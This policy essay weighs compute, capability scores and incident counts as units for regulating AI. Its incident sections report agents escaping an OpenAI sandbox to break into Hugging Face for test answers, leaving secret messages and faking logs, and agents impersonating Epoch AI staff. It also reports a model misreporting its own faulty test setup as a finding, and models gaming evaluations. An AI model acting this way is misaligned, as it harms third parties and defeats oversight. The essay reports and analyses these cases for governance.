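Experts disagree about whether compute thresholds should be raised or lowered. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, with periodic reviews. Anthropic, which supported 10²⁶ in California, now wants 10²⁵. As in Anthropic's dispute with Sacks, the right figure depends on whether the threshold should follow the frontier or mark a particular level of capability. Regulators who want it to mark a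 level of capability need to test what models near the threshold can do.

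## Can capability scores serve as the unit?

A capability score measures what a model can do, which is one step closer to harm than compute is. A single test makes a poor unit because models soon outgrow it. If every leading model scores 99%, or every one scores 1%, the test can't show which is strongest. To get around this, Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and METR measures tasks by how long they take people.

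### From many tests to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability, C, and that each test, or benchmark, has a level of difficulty, D, on the same scale:

Expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores on that test rise as models improve.

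Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

These Epoch AI scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on three mathematics tests show why this works even when models have taken different tests. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong pupils, and FrontierMath is much harder.

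| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 1% | no score |
| GPT-5 | no score | 87% | 25% |

To keep the sums simple, suppose all three tests have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME at 0.

1. Running the curve backwards turns a score p into ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty.
2. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4's 1% gives −4.6 and GPT-5's 87% gives 1.9. The test's difficulty is 0, so these are the models' capabilities.
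3. GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K puts it 2.4 above that test, which must therefore have a difficulty of −7.0. GPT-5's 25% on FrontierMath puts it 1.1 below, so FrontierMath has a difficulty of 3.0.
4. The formula can now fill in the blanks. GPT-5 should get over 99.9% on GSM8K, and GPT-4 should get about 0.05% on FrontierMath.

The two models share only one test, which is enough to place all three tests and both models on one scale but makes the result fragile. If GPT-4's true score on the shared test were 0.5% instead of 1%, the gap between the models would grow by about a tenth. The real index reduces this problem by requiring at least four test results for every model. It also fits a separate slope for each test.

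### What a point means

Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126. As with degrees Celsius, the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80.

Differences between scores are more meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal rises multiply a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor. But this equivalence depends on the S-shaped curve the researchers chose, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, lists the free choice of curve among the caveats for such scales.

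Capability scores cannot be added. Two models with 150 points each do not amount to one with 300, and a company that runs a million copies of a model gets the same score as a company that runs a single copy. A government could count the models above 150 points or track the highest score, but it could not calculate a national total to cap or divide.

The index does summarise test results well, and models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explains 81% of the variation between models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95.

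The exceptions matter for risk because an overall score can hide a dangerous strength in one field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's model 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software tests alone. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. A model that was excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at everything else would look harmless on the index.

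Capability scores also depend on which tests are chosen. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a rival benchmark from 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That selection suits investors, but a regulator worried about errors in welfare decisions would want government tasks included.

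A model's score can also change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch AI recalculates every score together when new results arrive. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's comparison, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166 on 23 October. A two-point shift would matter to any rule with a fixed score, such as a proposal tied to 205 points. Climate negotiators solved a similar problem by freezing one edition of the GWP values. Regulators could freeze an edition of the index too, but its tests would soon be too easy for new models.

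### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a more familiar unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR measures it in three steps:

1. It pays skilled people to complete over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them.
2. It gives the model tools such as a command line and runs it on each task six times.
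3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

This resembles Epoch AI's method, except that METR measures each task's difficulty by timing people on it instead of inferring it from other models' scores. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people. The model usually finishes them several times faster.

According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026). That is more than 14 doublings. When Epoch AI launched its index, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points.

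Nobody has shown that each doubling of a model's time horizon is an equal step in ability. Moving from two-second tasks to four-second tasks may take only a little more knowledge, while moving from 8-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks may require the model to notice and repair its own earlier mistakes. Time horizons also can't be added together. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

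The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. A wiki page that records METR's measurements gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes in February 2026, before METR corrected an error in its calculations. At 80% success, the horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes. If the same curve held to 99%, the horizon would be about nine seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately.

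Even the 50% figure is imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The method is therefore least reliable for the strongest models, which regulators most want to measure. METR also expects horizons to differ by factors of a hundred or more across other kinds of valuable work.

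### Ceilings and floors

A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% for the model. MindStudio, a software company, explains that OpenAI used an adapted setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. This may be fair if OpenAI's products normally do the same, but OpenAI's launch chart compared the result with scores from older models that had no such help. A law that used a score on this test as its limit would have to specify the setup, just as a compute law has to specify which operations count.

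*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that the Epoch index takes each model's best score on a test across all the settings people have tried. The index therefore measures what a model can do under good conditions.

The floor, or what a model can do every time, may be much lower. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of answering correctly five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The same model therefore has a failure rate of 3% when scored on one try and about 14% when it must get all five right.

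Different risks depend on different ends of this range. The ceiling matters when a criminal asks a model to find a way into a bank's computers, because he can try a hundred times and needs only one success. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs it to be right every time, so its risk depends on the floor. One number can't represent both, and raising the floor makes the hospital safer without making the criminal less dangerous.

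Models can also perform differently on tests and at work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their own organisation and graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

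Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. Those two scored about the same on the index, but on real work Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. Epoch AI has only a small set of tasks, so the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere, but it is large for two models with nearly the same index score.

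### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

General scores mix useful abilities with dangerous ones, so companies also test for the dangerous ones directly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. In many of them, the company sets capability thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one.

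A capability threshold is usually a description in words, for example that a model could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. No company can test this directly, so it collects indirect evidence. It may start with written questions about laboratory work, which are cheap, and then ask specialists to test how much the model helps them. If the model does badly at everything, the company can conclude that the model is below the threshold. If it does well, the company still has to judge whether a novice could use its answers in a laboratory.

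Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. In such cases a company acts as if its model has crossed the threshold, although nobody has shown that it has. This is sensible when the possible harm is so great, but it doesn't give regulators a quantity they can add up. Two models can both be past the threshold while one is far more dangerous than the other.

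The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues observe that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a company could miss a dangerous ability.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to run a trial with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that simulate building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff who judged the samples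 did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have left a novice's chances of success unchanged or slightly lower, but they could also have more than doubled them.

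The trial could not narrow this down because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need more than 500 people.

Even so, the trial measured things that a benchmark can't. Leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but a novice in a laboratory also has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and handle cells without contaminating them. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. A company that judged the danger from written tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the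 models could help these participants.

Such trials are slow, and the technology changes while they run. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight weeks ended. The researchers published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by December the models they had tested were more than a year old. METR's time horizon doubles about every seven months, so it would have doubled twice since the trial ended, although it measures performance on software tasks, not biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. They also expect novices to get better at using AI, which no test of the model alone would detect.

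### Scores compared with compute

Scores still have a strong advantage over compute, because they include the effects of better methods. OpenAI trained o1-high with only slightly more compute than GPT-4o, but Ho and colleagues put them 0.51 units apart on the index's original scale, which is nearly a year of progress by the leading models. They also estimate that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, though the plausible range is from no fall to fiftyfold. A compute threshold therefore needs regular adjustment, while a score threshold can stay the same as long as the tests still work.

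The index can also measure how much capability extra compute adds. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times as much compute raised capability by 0.28 to 0.46 units. That range spans less than a factor of two, which makes it about as precise as the estimate of warming per tonne of carbon. But the gain depends on how many times larger the training run becomes, not on how many FLOP the developer adds. By Ho and colleagues' formula, an extra 10²⁴ FLOP raises capability about 70 times as much for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as for one trained with 10²⁶. Permits for equal amounts of compute would therefore allow very unequal gains in capability, even within one family of models.

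Regulators get capability scores later than compute figures, so they could use compute to decide which models to test and scores to decide what to do about those models, much as Heim and Koessler propose.

The main objection to capability scores is that they measure ability rather than harm. Two models with the same score pose different risks if one company blocks requests for help with attacks and the other lets anyone download its model and remove the safeguards. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, so any given ability may not stay limited to closed models for long.

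Models have become better at hacking, but this has not yet led to a matching rise in recorded harm. Epoch AI data, linked in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), show that cyber incidents have stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Defenders may be using the same models to fix weaknesses, or criminals may be slow to adopt them. A capability score can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure what people do with a model.

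## Can incident counts serve, or must one measure causes?

Incident counts measure harm that has already happened. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to empty somebody's bank account, the loss counts regardless of the model's size or test score. Deciding what to count is difficult, and totals for the AI security failures of 2026 range from zero to tens of thousands.

### Who counts what

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, which has been public since 2020. Most reports are news articles. Editors accept events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. If twenty newspapers cover one crash, they file all twenty articles under one incident number.

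The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of volunteers to scan the world's news and group articles about the same event. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which AI plausibly could have. Researchers at MIT run a tracker that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity, so it misses whatever the database misses.

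| Count | What qualifies | Who reports | Duplicates | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Anyone, with editors' approval | Editors group reports by event | A death and an insult each count once |
| OECD monitor | Harm, with hazards listed separately | Software that reads the news | Software groups articles | Separates harm from possible harm |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's entries | No new reports | As in the database | A language model grades each entry |
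| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developers of the largest models, and the public | State officials review reports | Mostly limited to death, injury or catastrophe |

Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor lists thousands in all. Both depend on journalists, so they readily include a fake video of a president but usually miss a wrongly rejected job application.

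### How a count can double while AI gets safer

Suppose people use an AI assistant a billion times in one year and four billion times in the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per billion uses | 100 | 50 |

The count has doubled, but each use is half as likely to cause an incident. A customer choosing an assistant needs the rate, while a government that wants to cap harm needs the total, because twice as many people have been hurt. Similarly, a car that emits half as much carbon dioxide per kilometre still emits twice as much overall if its owner drives four times as far.

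Better reporting, like more use, can raise the incident count. Suppose 2,000 incidents occur in each of two years while use quadruples. If journalists notice one in twenty in the first year and one in ten in the second, the reported count doubles from 100 to 200, even though harm hasn't changed and the true rate per use has fallen by three-quarters. Editors can also raise the count by widening their definition of an incident, for example to include near misses.

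Self-driving cars largely avoid these problems because, as Tech Policy Press points out, American regulators require crash reports and the cars' own data show how far they have driven. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has twice the crash rate of one with 30 crashes in 30 million. In hiring, nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when AI helped to reject somebody, so nobody knows how many decisions AI shapes.

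Hospitals have better records, but there are several possible denominators for an incident rate. In a hypothetical hospital, AI played a part in 12 cases of harm in a year. Its software produced 6 million outputs, clinicians responded to 300,000 of its recommendations, and 60,000 patient visits involved it. The rate is 2 per million outputs, 40 per million recommendations or 200 per million visits. If the hospital switches on background alerts that nobody reads, it can double the outputs and halve the first rate without making any patient safer.

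Even an accurate rate doesn't show that AI caused the harm, because some of those 12 patients might have suffered the same harm under a doctor working alone. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar patients treated with and without AI.

The AI Incident Database, MIT researchers and Arcadia Impact are working together on part of the problem. They want to sort types of incident into phases, from rare to rapidly spreading to endemic, using estimates of how often harm occurs and how widely people use the systems. This would be closer to epidemiology than to a count of incidents, but it depends on usage figures that companies mostly keep private.

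### One attack or 17,600?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible, one already public and the other unreleased.

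*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for legislators, cites 17,600 hacking actions over four days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working without supervision) found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. A database could reasonably record one attack, 700 attackers or 17,600 actions. Most would record one attack, giving it the same weight as a chatbot's bad advice about a refund.

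The totals for other such cases vary just as much. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats, described them to California legislators at a hearing on 10 August (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). By November the state governor's office was referring to "dozens" of escapes from test environments. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a news report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong.

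Mission Local reports that California's SB 53 covered none of the cases that companies had disclosed. These totals can all be correct, because they cover different periods and companies, and an experiment can go wrong without anyone being attacked. But a regulator who set a limit of 50 incidents a year would find that the industry had either no incidents or hundreds of times too many, depending on how "incident" was defined.

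### Why California's law did not count it

At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency office, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law has two barriers that could have kept it out. It requires reports only about models above its compute line of 10²⁶ operations, and the event must be one of four kinds. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists them:

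- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

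Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the attack against each of these categories. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out every category except deception. They found deception arguable, because in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to solve the task.

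California's AI law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skills and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

Later evidence makes it easier to argue that the event involved deception. According to Mission Local, an independent METR report published in late August found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The remaining obstacle is that the event must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet, because most improvements in a model's abilities slightly increase the damage it could do.

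The harm definition was therefore probably enough to exclude the attack, even if both models were above the compute line. The compute line may also have excluded it, since these accounts don't include how much compute OpenAI used to train the models. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that no company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. She separately criticised its bar for harm, which is 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Mission Local takes "thresholds" to mean the level of threat, but she more likely meant the size of the models, since she treated the bar for harm as a separate problem.

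Guru responded by asking whether legislators should lower the training compute threshold for frontier models, and said that one of the models in Anthropic's own cases was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages reports for models below the threshold but doesn't require them. A lower threshold would help with cases like the one Guru cited, but it would not have made the Hugging Face attack clearly reportable.

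From January 2027, SB 53 also requires the emergency office to publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could show none for 2026 if nobody has reported an incident that fits the definition.

### California's November review

In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The review's conclusions appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state:

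- expand incident reporting;
- set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving companies to write their own;
- require independent testing during training and development as well as at release;
- require companies to have verified ways of shutting models down, with power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency;
- take power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

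Only the first of these recommendations concerns the count. The others would apply before anyone is harmed, so California responded to an uncounted incident mainly by proposing to regulate causes more closely. The recommendations still need legislation, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office.

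### How much of a loss is AI's?

Suppose thieves take $6 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange after months of preparation. They trick employees into giving them passwords, then hijack one of the exchange's AI tools to move the money. The tool is the only part of the plan that uses AI.

An incident database can record this theft as an AI incident, since an AI system was involved. A database that also adds up losses has to choose a figure. Entering the whole $6 billion would ignore that people planned the theft and carried out much of it by ordinary means, while entering nothing would ignore that the thieves might have failed without the tool.

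Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many lung cancers are due to smoking, and their method would give a figure in between:

Share due to AI = (chance of success with the tool − chance without it) ÷ chance with it

If the tool raised the thieves' chance of success from 20% to 30%, a third of the loss, or $2 billion, would be due to AI. If it raised the chance from 5% to 30%, $5 billion would be. Epidemiologists can estimate such chances by comparing thousands of smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can rerun a single theft with and without the tool, so any percentage would be a guess.

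Guru gave legislators the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did 80–90% of the work, but that doesn't mean it caused 80–90% of the harm, because people chose the targets and might have managed without it by using a bigger team.

Sometimes people disagree about whether AI was involved. Guru told the same hearing that attackers had broken into roughly 30 Minnesota water systems in one night in July, with no known use of AI. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later discussed the water attacks and cited an industry report that an adversary had used leading AI models to plan attacks on such control systems.

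Measuring tonnes of carbon dioxide avoids most of the problems of counting incidents. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, but an inspector can measure the station's emissions, and scientists can estimate the average effect of a tonne. Instead of attributing each event separately, researchers can study one general relation between emissions and harm, and revise it when needed. No one has yet established such a relation for AI.

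### Early measures and late ones

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, weighs four kinds of threshold for deciding whom to regulate. They are based on the developer, the model's cost, its capabilities, and its impact, such as the number of commercial users. The table adds recorded harm for comparison.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | Who can check it | Link to harm | Use against a rare catastrophe |
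|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's size | Before training | Auditors | Very weak | Little, as small firms can be dangerous |
| Training cost or compute | Before training | Auditors and cloud companies | Weak, and changes with better methods | Can trigger checks in time |
| Capability | During or after training | Testers with access to the model | Closer, but depends on safeguards and users | Can reveal a dangerous ability in time |
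| Number of users | After release | Mostly the company itself | Shows how many people are exposed | Misses unreleased models |
| Recorded harm | After the event | Investigators with access to logs | Direct, if AI caused the harm | Shows nothing until one happens |

The Hugging Face attack shows how late an outcome measure can be. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, the attack came in July, and METR reported in late August. California's recommendations will reach a new governor in January, at least seven months after the warning signs, and frontier models improve a great deal in that time. A user count would also have missed the unreleased model because it had no customers.

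Harm can be slow to appear and hard to verify. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The groups also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The model METR used to analyse the evidence belonged to the same family as one of the attackers. Checking a compute figure against a cloud company's records is much simpler.

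SB 53 requires officials to make yearly recommendations for updating its definitions. They must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour measuring causes, and a count of harms fails the first because a model's harms can't be counted before it is trained.

Harm counts are still useful for frequent harms such as fraud, car crashes or hospital errors, because a regulator can learn from one year's cases in time to prevent some of the next year's. Compute gives almost no information about these harms anyway. Measuring causes matters most when the first case would do too much damage for society to wait and learn from it.

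### What zero catastrophes can show

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no AI system has clearly caused mass deaths. To see how much reassurance this offers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p each year and the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time comes from:

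(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The shortcut works well only for periods of about 30 years or more, so the first row of the table uses the full formula.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | about 10% |
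| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The 53% is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the record doesn't show that the risk is high. A government would care a great deal whether the yearly chance was 1% or 10%, but four clean years aren't enough to tell which it is. They would happen 96% of the time with a chance of 1% and 66% of the time with a chance of 10%.

Counting uses instead of years doesn't help. If people have used AI 10 billion times without a catastrophe, the chance per use is probably below 3 in 10 billion. At that limit, another 10 billion uses would still bring three catastrophes on average. The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same, but the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not, so the early years are little guide to the next year's risk.

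Even a count of zero catastrophes depends on how catastrophe is defined. SB 53 sets a threshold of $1 billion in losses. If a frontier model stole $6 billion without meaningful human oversight, a count based on that law would show one catastrophe, while a count based on mass deaths would still show none.

### Verified harm reports and near misses

The standard, independently verified system that Esmer and Ozel propose in Knowledge at Wharton would produce a better count of harms. A standard definition would prevent the same summer's failures from being counted as zero in one place and thousands in another, and verification would make it harder for companies to leave out embarrassing cases. Calculating a rate would still require usage figures from companies, and even the most careful audit would provide no information about catastrophes if none had been recorded.

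Near misses can supply some of the missing information because they are much more common. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes one from October. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers that didn't exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they recognized it as a copy and twice went back to the real one.

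Nobody was harmed and no law required a report, but both organisations published accounts. Epoch AI also proposed that testers should get consent before a test, monitor agents during it and report fully afterwards. Neely sees voluntary reports like these as the start of a safety record that regulators can later build on, but admits that two reports are a small base and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

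Arnold and Llerena would make such reporting compulsory. A company would have to report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or revealed that safety measures had failed, whether or not anyone was hurt. To keep costs down, most reports could be periodic and confidential. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53, also want fuller reports on serious incidents. They warn that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. Near misses are one of the few kinds of evidence that governments can get before harm occurs.

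To turn near misses into a measure of risk, a regulator would need to know how often they become catastrophes. If there were 40 escapes a year and one in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 4%. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 33%. That fraction would convert near misses into expected catastrophes, much as a global warming potential (GWP) converts other gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide, but nobody has measured it for AI.

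A near-miss count also depends on how thoroughly a company checks its logs. Anthropic found three cases in 141,000 logs, a rate of one in 47,000. A company that checked 1,000 logs and found nothing could conclude, by the rule of three, only that its rate was probably below one in 333, a limit about 140 times Anthropic's rate. Yet a simple tally would show no incidents for that company and three for Anthropic. If a government capped near misses or fined companies for each one, the easiest way to comply would be to stop checking the logs.

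## Does a unit of AI carry the same risk everywhere?

A regulator can let a steelworks emit an extra tonne of carbon dioxide if a power station emits a tonne less, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere and causes the same warming whichever plant emits it. To let AI companies trade like this, the regulator would need a unit that can be summed and that carries about the same risk whoever uses it. Training compute can in principle be summed, but equal totals can carry very different risks.

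### Ten small models or one large one

Suppose ten companies each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, while another company uses the same total, 10²⁶ FLOP, to train a single model. Judging by Ho and colleagues' figures for Meta's Llama models, the tenfold difference in compute per model is worth roughly six to ten months of progress by the leading models. If all the companies use the same methods, the large model will therefore be able to do things that none of the small ones can.

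Using the ten small models together closes little of that gap. If each has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one will succeed 65% of the time. But a single small model could do about as well by making ten attempts.

Which option is more dangerous depends on the harm. Suppose designing a certain virus takes slightly more ability than the small models have. Then only the large model adds to that risk. Fraud takes much less ability, so any of the models would do, and a fraudster needs only one company with weak safeguards. If each company has an independent 5% chance of leaving a serious gap in its safeguards, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten does, compared with 5% for the large model's developer. A cap on total FLOP would treat the two options as equal.

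Training compute also stays the same however many people use a model. A model with 70 billion parameters fits in a file of about 140 gigabytes, which a company can copy to thousands of computers without further training. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were copies of two models. A coal power station's emissions, by contrast, rise with the amount of electricity it produces.

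A regulator could also count inference compute. Running the 70-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inference would match that after 45 trillion tokens, or about 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. This count would rise with use, but it would not separate harmful uses from harmless ones, because generating a cake recipe takes about as many operations as generating malicious software of the same length.

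### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to anyone. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards and was limited to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about topics like hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model.

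Fable made no progress on tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks when Anthropic set the classifiers to block such requests outright, though the testers did not try to evade the safeguards. Separately, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. The safeguards make misuse much harder but probably not impossible. Fable and Mythos would need the same number of compute permits, although Mythos is far more useful to a hacker.

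A developer gives up most of this control if it publishes a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and that the developer can't easily monitor what they do with it. Websites that host the file can delete it, which may stop casual users, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

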